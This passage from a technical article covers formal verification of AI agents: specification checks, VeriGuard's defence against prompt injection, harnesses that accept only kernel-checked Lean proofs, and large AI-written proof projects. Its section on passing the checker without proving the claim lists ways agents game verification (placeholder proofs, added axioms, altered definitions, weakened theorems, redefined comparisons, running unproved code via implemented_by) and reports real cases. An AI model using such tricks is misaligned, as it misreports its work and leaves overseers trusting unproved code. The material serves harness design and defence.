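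Failed proofs need checking too, because a proof can fail without the postcondition having caught the fault. Misu and colleagues examined an earlier scoring method that counts how many damaged programs fail verification. They found that a postcondition ruled out the faulty behaviour in only 27% of the failures, and the rest were timeouts or other failures. A programmer should therefore count a fault as caught only if Dafny's error message points to the postcondition.

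*MutDafny* (2025) presents a tool that automatically makes such changes to Dafny programs. The paper also reports that IronSpec, an earlier tool that can alter the specification instead, found two faults this way in the specifications of 14 Dafny methods.

### Showing the rule to someone who knows the business

The finance manager knows what the company meant but probably can't read Dafny. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) studies one remedy, in which the language model explains each formula and links its parts to parts of the original sentence. But a model can explain the sentence correctly even if its formula means something else. It is safer to show the manager the formula's consequences as well, such as "with €19,000 already paid, the agent may pay another €5,000". A solver can generate these from the formula itself.

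The expert also has to check the vocabulary. In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, members of a band may download the tracks on its album. If the system records only that someone has the role "band member", a member of any band can download them. Later checks can't find this mistake because they all use the same vocabulary. The invoice agent would have a similar fault if the system recorded that a manager had approved an invoice but not the amount approved.

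### The PocketFlow specification experiment

Moon and Varshney built some of these precautions into the AI pipeline that wrote the PocketFlow specification. The step that derives the safety property receives the interface and a template for the property, but not the code. They call this an information barrier. A later step receives the code and models the program, but can't weaken the property.

They argue that the barrier makes tautological specifications impossible, because the property depends only on the interface, the template and the language model's weights. But the code can still influence the property indirectly, because the earlier step that describes the interface also explores the code. PocketFlow has also been public since 2024, so its code may have been in the language model's training data.

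Each specification must pass three gates before the final proof attempt:

- **Resolution.** Dafny must be able to parse and type-check it within 30 seconds.
- **Vacuity.** The pipeline removes almost all of the invariant and empties the proofs of the lemmas. Verification must then fail, since otherwise the specification required almost nothing.
- **Discrimination.** A language model puts a plausible mistake in the proof file, and verification must fail again.

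Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline twice on each of the two PocketFlow workflows, once with the barrier and once without. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens. Runs without the barrier used 25–56% more tokens than those with it, because the model also had to read the code. Every path passed all three gates.

For the file-reading agent, the barrier made little difference. Without it, the specification included a few details from the code, such as source line numbers in comments, but it still constrained the program.

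The document-retrieval agent may read only documents on an approved list. The template had fields for tool calls and approved tools but none for documents. With the barrier, the language model treated each document as a tool call, so the rule "every tool call is on the approved list" restricted the documents. Without the barrier, it correctly didn't count documents as tool calls and left the list of calls empty at every step. The rule was vacuous, like the invoice agent's rule about `paid`, and didn't restrict the documents. This version also passed all three gates.

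The gates missed the omission because they test whether the proof depends on its invariant, not whether each safety property ever applies to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that every list in a safety property can become non-empty in some reachable state. A programmer can do something similar by having Dafny try to prove that `paid` is always empty, since the daily limit guarantees nothing if that proof succeeds.

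One omission proves that the gates can miss a vacuous rule, but four runs are too few to estimate how often they do. Even four faultless runs would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% at the 95% confidence level. The experiment also provides little evidence that the barrier achieves its main purpose, because the runs without it produced no tautological rules either.

### VeriGuard

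*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole process of turning a plain-language request into a run-time check. A language model writes a policy as a Python function, together with logical conditions the function must meet. The system lists ambiguities in the request and asks the user to resolve them, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available. It then generates tests, and Nagini, a verifier for Python, tries to prove that the function meets the conditions. If a test or proof fails, the model revises its work. The finished policy checks each of the agent's actions before execution.

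The main evaluation used Agent Security Bench, which attacks ten agents with prompt injections, poisoned memory and hidden triggers. VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to 0% with all four models. A simpler guardrail achieved the same result by having a language model judge each action directly, without policy code or a proof. The two differed in how much useful work the agents completed under attack.

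| Agent's model | Successful attacks, no defence | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, guardrail | Tasks completed, VeriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.9% | 42.1% | 40.2% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 56.7% | 51.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.7% | 43.1% | 44.6% | 57.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.9% | 89.0% | 68.3% | 85.1% |

Much of VeriGuard's lead may come from how it responds to a violation. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents completed 38.1% of tasks when VeriGuard blocked the whole action and 63.3% when it stopped only the offending tool call and asked the agent for a new plan. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate fell to 0% before they added the formal proof, so this benchmark can't show whether the proof prevents any attacks.

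VeriGuard made no mistakes on a test of access to hospital databases. Its accuracy on rules for web browsing was 95.1–97.2%, depending on the model, slightly below the 98.4% reported for AGrail, which uses a language model to check actions.

VeriGuard has no barrier like Moon and Varshney's. The language model sees the previous version of the policy code when it revises the conditions, and it may change either the code or the conditions after a failed proof, so the conditions could end up restating the code. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the conditions by hand.

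While the agent runs, another language model extracts the policy's inputs from the agent's text. If that model read €50,000 as €5,000, a proof that the policy refuses payments above €5,000 would not stop the €50,000 payment. An agent with typed actions avoids this problem because the runtime checks the same number it sends to the bank.

### How often translations go wrong

In their review, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the whole field. They conclude that language models usually translate plain language into well-formed formulas, but the formulas often have the wrong meaning. For temporal logic, leading models get the syntax right more than 90% of the time. For open-ended tasks, no study in the review reports a rate of errors in meaning below 10%. The review's best-known figures, 24.8% to 34.2% correct in meaning, come from a single benchmark.

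*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark in which models translate puzzles about stacking blocks, moving balls and painting tiles into PDDL, a language for planning problems. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a solvable puzzle, but only 24.8% described the right one. Gemma 2 27B reached 34.2% after training on the task.

These figures are a poor guide to safety rules for today's agents, because the models date from 2024 and the puzzles contain no safety rules. Many errors were also about notation. The models often added object types to puzzles that don't use them, and accuracy rose a lot when Zuo and colleagues ignored types. The evidence on temporal logic isn't specifically about agents either. When three of the review's authors rescreened a sample of papers, they all voted to exclude three of the translation studies because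 they weren't specifically about agents, but the review kept them.

Newer results show the same pattern. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that 93.7% of the temporal-logic formulas it generated were well formed, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. Automatic checks for syntax, contradictions and triviality passed 86.2%, so at least 58% of the formulas passed every check but had the wrong meaning. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) therefore adds a second language model to judge meaning when it translates agents' instructions into Cedar, though that model can also make mistakes.

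Access rules seem much easier to translate. In an earlier study that Vatsa and colleagues cite, reasoning models wrote policies equivalent to the correct ones 93.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for models without reasoning. Wang and colleagues turned off their models' reasoning mode, so their results may also underestimate what current models can do.

### Drafting by machine or by hand

AutoCedar is the best evidence here for automatic drafting. On 200 tasks with known correct policies, it wrote a policy equivalent to the correct one 89.0% of the time, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Vatsa and colleagues also derived 316 requests from documents about healthcare, education and conference management, and AutoCedar decided 268 of them correctly, compared with 109 for direct drafting. But 22 of the 200 policies were wrong, and a company can't tell which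 ones without an independent statement of what it wants.

People make mistakes in rules too, as IronSpec's two faults suggest. No study seems to have compared experts and current models fairly, by giving both the same requirements and the same time. *Intent Formalization* (2026) reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. Such postconditions are useful for finding faults, but this result doesn't justify relying on them alone.

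For the invoice agent, a person should write the rules. There are only four, the payment formula fits on one line, and a mistake could cost €20,000 a day. A language model is more useful for suggesting harms the company forgot and requests close to the limits. For a hospital with hundreds of pages of access requirements, writing all the rules by hand is probably too slow, and a process like AutoCedar's makes more sense, with people approving the pieces.

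In either case, the author of the rule shouldn't be the only author of the examples. The company's limit applies to a calendar day. If one model writes both the rule and the examples, and reads "a day's payments" as the last 24 hours, every example will pass even though the rule is wrong.

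## Building a development harness that accepts only checked proofs

Once the finance manager has approved the rules, the company can have an AI agent write the payment code, or even the whole runtime, along with a proof that the code follows the rules. The agent will keep working until the development harness accepts the result, so any way to get code accepted without a real proof is a weakness in the harness.

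### From specification to merge

The work goes through five steps:

1. A person approves the specification, and the harness stores it where the agent can't edit it.
2. The agent writes the code and the proof.
3. The harness copies them into a clean environment and runs the proof checker.
4. If the check fails, the harness returns the errors and the agent tries again.
5. If it succeeds, the harness rebuilds the whole project with the change and merges it only if every proof still passes.

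*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents write and verify whole software projects in Lean, uses a strict method for the first three steps. Markers in the files show where an agent may write. The harness inserts only the text between the markers into a fresh copy of the original project. This discards any changes the agent made elsewhere, such as weakening a specification or deleting a theorem.

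The clean environment also prevents accidental errors. In *Improving Analytic Constants via Interpretable AI-Guided Lean Proof Refinement* (2026), one agent evaluates proofs. It sometimes read compiled output cached from an earlier attempt, so its report on a new proof described the old one. It now deletes the compiled files before each check. The agent also has instructions never to edit proofs, but it could still do so through its shell, so a company should enforce such a ban with file permissions.

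For the fourth step, the harness in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets agents run Lean as often as they like on scratch copies but allows only 40 official checks per theorem. The agents passed 71% of the theorems at the first official check, and none needed more than seven. The harness then rechecks every accepted proof in a clean copy of the repository. Useful error messages let an agent work for hours without supervision. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days.

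An agent also needs a way to report that a specification is impossible to meet. For example, no program can both allow every payment that keeps the day's total within €25,000 and block every payment that takes it above €20,000. Ye and colleagues accept a machine-checked proof that a specification is impossible or that several specifications conflict, and a person then corrects the specification. Serbanuta and colleagues let an agent return a theorem it believes is false, along with its reason.

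The last step matters most when several agents work at once, because two changes that each pass on their own can fail when combined. The harness should therefore check the combined version before merging.

### A payment function in Lean

The person who owns the rules locks this file:

```
def limit : Nat := 20000

def SafePay (f : Nat → Nat → Option Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ t a t', f t a = some t' → t' = t + a ∧ t' ≤ limit

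def UsefulPay (f : Nat → Nat → Option Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ t a, t + a ≤ limit → f t a = some (t + a)
```

The function f takes the day's total t and a payment a. It returns the new total wrapped in `some` if it allows the payment, and `none` if it refuses. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up, so a payment can't be negative.

`SafePay` requires every new total to equal t + a and to be at most €20,000. `UsefulPay` requires f to allow every payment that fits within the limit, which rules out a function that refuses everything. Together they determine f's result for every t and a.

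Suppose the agent's first attempt contains the faulty comparison from earlier:

```
def pay (t a : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if t < limit then some (t + a) else none

theorem pay_safe : SafePay pay := by
  intro t a t' h
  unfold pay at h
  split at h
  · simp at h; omega
  · simp at h
```

The `split` command divides the proof into two cases, one for each branch of the `if`. In the second case, the function refuses the payment, so there is no new total to check. In the first, `omega`, an automatic procedure for whole-number arithmetic, has to show that t + a is at most the limit. The available facts establish only that t is below the limit, which isn't enough, so Lean rejects the proof and the harness returns the goal that `omega` couldn't prove.

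The agent then corrects the comparison and adds the second theorem:

```
def pay (t a : Nat) : Option Nat :=
  if t + a ≤ limit then some (t + a) else none

theorem pay_safe : SafePay pay := by
  intro t a t' h
  unfold pay at h
  split at h
  · simp at h; omega
  · simp at h

theorem pay_useful : UsefulPay pay := by
  intro t a h
  simp [pay, h]
```

The proof of `pay_safe` is the same as before. It now succeeds because the `if` establishes exactly the fact that `omega` needs.

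### Passing the checker without proving the claim

Instead of correcting the comparison, the agent could have tried to get the faulty function accepted.

| What the agent does | Example | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Skips a step | It writes `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof | List everything the theorem assumes |
| Adds an axiom | It declares `axiom trust_me : SafePay pay` | Allow only Lean's three standard axioms |
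| Changes a definition | It sets `limit` to 20,000,000 | Restore or compare every locked definition |
| Weakens the theorem | It proves the rule only for payments of €0 | Compare the theorem with the locked statement |
| Exploits the checker | It stores a theorem that Lean's kernel has never checked | Recheck the proof separately, ideally with a second kernel |

**Skipped steps and added axioms.** A Lean file that contains `sorry` still compiles, with a warning. A theorem may look complete even though a lemma it uses has no proof. Searching the text for words such as `sorry` and `axiom` is a useful first check, but a macro can hide them. The command `#print axioms pay_safe` is more reliable because it lists every axiom that the theorem and its lemmas depend on, including `sorryAx` if a proof is missing. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* names three harmless standard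 axioms: `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. The harness in *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) uses it and forbids the agent from adding imports, because an imported file can hide a redefinition.

Checking axioms can also reject true claims. In Ye and colleagues' tests, the check rejected 368 results, mostly because an agent had used `native_decide`. This command runs compiled code to test a claim and adds the answer as an axiom. On one project, GPT-5.5 used it to show that encoding and then decoding any of 58 characters gives back the same character. The claim is true, but the kernel hasn't checked it, so anyone who accepts it must also trust Lean's compiler. For payment code, it's safer to reject such a proof and let the agent find a longer one.

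An agent can change the meaning of the line `theorem pay_safe : SafePay pay` without editing it, by changing `limit` or `SafePay`, so comparing only that line isn't enough. *Comparator*, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, takes a trusted file containing the theorem and a second file containing the agent's proof, and checks that every definition used in the statement is the same in both. *SafeVerify* also compares a submission with a specification file, while *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) compares the syntax trees of the problem and the proof.

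Some tricks don't change the locked text. Lean looks up the meaning of symbols such as < by the type of the values, and an agent can add a new meaning with a higher priority. Ye and colleagues give an example that makes every "less than" comparison between decimal numbers true, which makes any specification that uses such a comparison easy to prove.

They also found a submission in which the agent proved one function correct but ran another. Asked to find the cheapest route through a network, the agent defined its function as "the cost of the cheapest route, if one exists", which made the proof trivial but gave the computer no way to calculate the answer. It then used Lean's `implemented_by` attribute to attach an ordinary route-finding program that it had proved nothing about. The program gave the right answer on all 20,440 test networks, so testing didn't expose the trick. An invoice agent's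 developer could prove `pay` correct and run a faulty replacement in the same way. Ye and colleagues now reject any submission that uses this attribute in its code.

**Weakened theorems.** *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) gives an example. The original claim is that √(ab) is at most (a + b)/2 for all non-negative numbers a and b. An agent instead states it only for numbers that are at least 1. Lean will accept a proof of this weaker statement, which doesn't cover a = 0.5. Similarly, an agent might add the assumption t + a ≤ limit to `pay_safe`, and the faulty payment function would then pass.

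If someone has locked a formal statement, software can detect these changes by exact comparison. Without a locked statement, somebody has to judge whether the theorem matches a description in ordinary language. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which 17.9% of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash marked as faithful were weaker than the original. GPT-6 Sol made no such mistakes, but recognised only 52.4% of the faithful statements.

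A harness should also ignore how many theorems an agent has proved and count only those in the locked file toward acceptance. Mickus and Petkevičius describe a session in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash proved 21 theorems that Lean's kernel accepted, none of which completed any part of the target.

**Faults in the checker.** Lean lets a proof file run programs while it compiles. Users need this to add new proof commands, but a hostile file could use it to add an unchecked theorem or take over the machine. *AXLE* (2026) offers a fast check that assumes the kernel checked every theorem. Its developers say this assumption rarely causes trouble with AI-written proofs. However, it isn't always safe, because the cheating agent described earlier switched off the kernel's check.

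Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the proof. Outside the sandbox, it rechecks the exported proof with Lean's kernel. It can also use nanoda, a separately written kernel, so a false proof would have to pass both. Comparator still relies on the sandbox and its own code. Its guarantee doesn't hold if someone has already compiled the agent's file on the same machine, since that could have altered the trusted file.

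The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious, but recommends Comparator only for high-risk uses such as prize competitions. Code that can pay out €20,000 a day seems risky enough to justify using it. The company can use faster checks while the agent works and run Comparator once before merging.

### Keeping a record of every attempt

*An Auditable Harness for AI-Assisted Lean Formalization* is a good model for the records a harness should keep. Its researchers had two models from the GPT-5 family prove six lemmas about differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Each model tried each lemma twice, giving 24 trials. For each one, the harness kept:

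- a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, which would change if anyone edited the prompt;
- the model's reply, or a note on its status;
- the Lean file taken from the reply;
- the compiler's output;
- the results of a scan for escape hatches;
- a check that the theorem and the definitions around it had not changed.

Of the 24 attempts, 21 compiled. One of the three failures used a lemma that didn't exist, and the other two had errors in their proof commands. All 24 kept the original theorem and definitions.

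The last result is encouraging but doesn't justify dropping the check. Even if the trials were independent, 24 successes would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with agents changing the statement up to 12% of the time. The researchers also warn that the models had probably seen similar proofs in training, and they present the trials as a demonstration of the harness, not a test of the models.

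Failed attempts are worth keeping because a company that saves only accepted proofs can't tell how often its agent tries to cheat. If the scan finds added axioms in one of every 200 attempts in March and one of every ten in June, someone should find out why. The company should also record the exact versions of Lean and its libraries, because it may be impossible to repeat a check years later without knowing them.

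### What VeriBench measures

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tests agents when nobody supplies the specification. Each of its 884 tasks gives an agent a Python program, and the agent must write a Lean version with tests, decide which theorems to state, and prove them. The main results come from 176 Lean files covering part of the benchmark.

The score combines three numbers between 0 and 1:

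- c, the share of the agent's files that Lean accepts as well formed;
- p, the average share of the agent's theorems that have complete proofs;
- m, a language model's estimate of how well the theorems match a set approved by human reviewers.

The score is the geometric mean, (c × p × m)^(1/3). For Codex it is (1.000 × 0.237 × 0.102)^(1/3) = 0.29. An ordinary average would have been 0.45, because the perfect result for well-formed files would have offset the two low ones.

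| Agent | Well-formed files (c) | Theorems proved (p) | Match with reference (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.102 | 0.29 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.22 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.058 | 0.10 |

All of Codex's files compiled, but it left most of its theorems unproved, and the theorems themselves were usually a poor match, so its score of 0.29 doesn't mean that it solved 29% of the tasks. Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* gives a simple example of a file that compiles with a theorem left unproved. The file defines a function that adds two numbers and passes two tests, but has `sorry` in place of the proof that the function adds correctly.

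The third number is the least certain. The estimate comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also runs the Claude Code agent. Miranda and colleagues compared a different AI judge with human ratings and found only a moderate correlation of 0.61. An agent may also get little credit for a useful theorem that isn't in the reference set.

Agents do much better when someone gives them the specification. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) let GPT-5.4, the model behind the Codex result, search Lean's mathematics library and revise its work over up to 50 model calls. The model met 95.0% of 423 specifications. In October 2026, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems about 1,007 competition programs, again with the specifications supplied. The tasks differ, so having to write the specifications may not explain the whole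 gap. But the results support having a person approve the specification and leaving the proof to the agent.

Whole projects are harder. Vero also supplies the specifications, 2,705 across 43 projects. The best agent in its August 2026 results, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 27 projects in the mode where it wrote both code and proofs. It proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Four agent set-ups tried one project, a digital piggy bank, both with and without having to write the code themselves, and all eight attempts proved the same 17 specifications and failed to prove the other 6. The 17 each concern a single request, for example that nobody but the owner can break the bank open, while the 6 that proved difficult concern every state that some sequence of requests can reach.

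`pay_safe` is like the 17 because it covers one payment. A proof that the invoice runtime keeps the daily limit over any sequence of requests is like the other six because it needs an invariant, which the agents had trouble finding. Newer models may do better, and a person can help by putting the invariant in the locked file.

### lean-zip

zlib is a widely used C library for compressing data. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, ten AI agents working on their own built a Lean version, called lean-zip, and proved it correct. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, credits the work to "a general-purpose AI" and adds that the new version passed zlib's test suite.

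One of the main theorems covers the round trip. For any data d smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level k,

decompress(compress(d, k)) = d.

The blog post's author tested the program by having a Claude agent fuzz it, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case they convinced Claude that the code was correct and it gave up. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried more than 105 million inputs. Claude also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib.

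The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found two bugs outside it.

The first was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes of memory. If n is the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes but may write far more, overwriting adjacent memory. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this if it lists an enormous size for its contents. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

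The second was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives, which had no theorems. This code reads a size from the file and requests that much memory without comparing it to the size of the file. A small file with a recorded size of several exabytes makes the program crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

Neither bug contradicts the round-trip theorem, which covers only data that lean-zip compressed itself. Both attacks used files that someone else made. The theorem would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, so lean-zip also needs its other proofs and its tests.

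The post compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, in which testers found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimiser. In both cases the proofs seem to have worked well where people used them. The runtime bug also matters for Agenra's core and the LLMbda interpreter, which run on Lean's runtime. Their proofs assume that the runtime works, so no check on the proofs would have found the bug.

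The company should therefore fuzz the finished invoice program as well as check its proofs. It should start with the code that reads the model's requests, because an attacker can influence their text and `pay_safe` applies only after the code has turned that text into numbers.

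## What AI-written proofs cost and cover

Fuzzing can find an input that crashes the invoice program, but it can't show that no such input exists. A proof can, but until recently few owners of an ordinary C library could have afforded one. In autumn 2026 two groups had AI agents write such proofs for existing software within weeks, and their results include figures a planner can use.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

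A fuzz test for a library is a short program that takes arbitrary bytes and passes them to one of the library's functions. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries and reports any crashes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company, in which Claude proved security properties of these libraries' compiled code. The work covered 239 fuzz tests across 123 libraries and took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

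For each test, the researchers took the program compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and expressed the test's expected outcome as a formal property of that program. Claude then wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it against the property. For a program P, the property is roughly:

for every input x smaller than 64 MB, P exits normally on x, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion.

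No fuzzer could cover these cases one at a time. There are already about 10²⁴ different inputs of just ten bytes.

Starting from fuzz tests avoids much of the work of writing specifications, because the libraries' developers had already chosen which functions to test and which assertions must hold. But the resulting specifications are often weak. If the invoice agent's PDF converter had such a proof, no PDF under 64 MB could crash it in the modelled environment, but it could still misread €50 as €500. The runtime would also have to refuse larger files and those of exactly 64 MB, because the proof doesn't cover them.

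A program with the faulty comparison T < 20,000 would also pass a no-crash proof, since it can pay out €24,000 and exit normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls this kind of fault a logic bug, meaning one that breaks an implicit rule about how the software should work. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

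The company could prove more by using assertions. It could write a fuzz test that turns arbitrary bytes into a sequence of payment requests, passes them to the payment code and asserts after each one that the day's total is at most €20,000. A proof that this assertion never fails would show that the code stays within the daily limit for every sequence that fits in the input. Someone would still have to check that the test calls the same code as the live system.

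### Why the proofs are so long

Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, according to the headline of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A more useful figure for planning comes from the Russian technology site OpenNET, where *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

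Even a library with a few hundred lines of C can produce a binary of that size. The modelled binaries are static, so they contain their own copies of the standard functions they use, such as those for allocating memory or reading input. The proof has to cover those functions as well as the library.

Machine code also needs more explanation than C. Take this line, which adds a byte from a buffer to a running total:

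```
if (n < len) total += buf[n];
```

On RISC-V, this might become four instructions: a conditional jump, an addition to find the address, a load from memory and another addition. In C, `buf` and `total` have names and types, but the processor has only numbers in registers. The proof has to show that the address is inside the buffer, that the registers contain the expected values and that the rest of memory hasn't changed. At 33 lines per instruction, this one line of C would need about 130 lines of proof. If the line were inside a loop, the proof would also need an invariant.

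In return, nobody has to trust the C compiler, because the proof is about its output. Nobody has to read the proof either, because once the statement is correct, it matters in theory only that a proof exists (Langley 2026, *We have proof automation now*). Langley gives two practical exceptions: a complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory, and engineers have traditionally had to structure proofs carefully so that they are easy to repair after the code changes.

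### The bugs and the missing conditions

OpenNET reports that while trying to prove that the programs never crash, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library. A failed proof attempt can lead to a bug like this because it shows exactly which fact is missing, such as a limit on a length field.

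An owner should check which version of a library the proof covers. If Claude had to patch the library first, a proof about the patched version doesn't protect someone still running the old one. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing proofs for targets that needed no code changes, along with specifications for targets that Claude couldn't prove.

The collaboration also produced two proofs of stronger properties. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also generated a Rust interpreter for part of Python, with a proof in Verus that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behavior. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on this interpreter and on CPython, the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, so up to about 850 programs behaved differently. OpenNET describes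 the differences as known edge cases.

The no-crash proofs assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory and particular behaviour from Linux. They don't cover hardware faults or dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared libraries when it starts. These conditions exclude most real installations. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic's caveat that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically against glibc, the usual Linux standard library. Anthropic's binaries used musl, a much simpler standard library.

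The difference is large even for `strcmp`, a function that compares two strings. Musl's version for RISC-V has 14 instructions. The version glibc selected for the x86 processor in Leip's project has 316, including 45 jumps. If proof length grew in proportion to instruction count, musl's version would need about 460 lines and glibc's more than 10,000. Glibc also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl before the program's own code begins.

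Leip's team, from the security companies Zellic and V12, nevertheless proved a property of a complete x86 program linked to glibc about six weeks after starting. But the program is single-threaded and statically linked, and the theorem assumes one specific processor. The theorem also does not rule out a crash during glibc's start-up, before the main function runs.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

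Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents proved a much richer property, namely that compiled code using libsignal protects messages as its designers intended. libsignal is the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal.

In this system, one agent writes specifications in Lean with human guidance, and a team of agents writes proofs without supervision. The system also includes a formal description of what each AArch64 (64-bit ARM) instruction does. As in the development harness described earlier, a proof counts only if Lean's kernel accepts it against the approved specification.

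The proofs cover two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two people agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. Among the proved properties are:

- **Authentication.** An attacker can't pass off a message as coming from someone else.
- **Forward secrecy.** Someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security.** After a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys.

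These properties hold under assumptions about the attacker, which differ between the two kinds of proof that Chaudhuri and colleagues used. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can decrypt a message without the key, whereas a computational proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker with limited computing power. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. A separate symbolic proof shows that the handshake's secret would stay safe from a future attacker with a quantum computer, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026).

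The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, according to the technical report. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the announcement, gives "over three million", so either figure is best treated as approximate. The more important number is the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that the proofs assume are correct. At 100 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, to check them all. Later projects can reuse the processor description, but each needs its own specification.

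The work took four weeks, and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. To test the specifications, the researchers put two historical bugs back into the program and, for each, obtained a machine-checked proof that the faulty program violated a security theorem. Such a proof is stronger evidence than a failed proof attempt, which might mean only that the agents stopped searching. Two bugs are too few to estimate how many others the specifications would catch.

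The tested binary was a small command-line program that uses libsignal to set up conversations between two people and exchange messages. The proof doesn't cover all of libsignal. It leaves out key generation, and an attacker who can predict a key doesn't need to break the protocol. It also doesn't cover the Signal app, which could in principle leak a message after decrypting it correctly. Signal's chief technology officer, Ehren Kret, said the work increased his confidence in the privacy protections Signal's code provides.

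### Sixteen fixes for an agent runtime

In September 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a production agent runtime, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the bugs such a run finds but argue that it doesn't show that the code is correct. When a language model rewrites a program in Lean, the result is the model's interpretation of the program. It may leave out an error path, and the proofs about it will still succeed. For the invoice agent, the Lean version might assume that the bank always replies, while the real program might retry after a timeout and pay twice.

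This weakness does much less harm when the goal is to find bugs. If Claude misreads the code and reports a bug that isn't there, an engineer can discover the mistake by trying to reproduce the bug, but nothing prompts anyone to check when a misreading makes Claude miss one. So the 16 fixes can be useful even if the Lean model is inaccurate, but a claim that no bugs remain depends on the model being accurate.

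Tolmach and Klaus cite evidence that language models often misread code. A benchmark team asked Claude for a TLA+ specification of Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent. Claude in effect reproduced the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications from leading language models scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real program.

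Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but their argument doesn't depend on that. They suggest using a formal definition of the programming language to translate the program mechanically. Engineers can then fix a translation mistake for every program by correcting the rule that caused it. An easier check is to run the model and the original program on the same random inputs and compare the results, as AWS does with Cedar.

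In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Opus 5.5 rewrite CPython functions in Lean, line by line. They tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. As with Cedar, only tests connect the copies to the production code. By November, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, and the project had produced 613,318 lines of Lean. It also led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of which concern faults that can crash Python or corrupt its memory.

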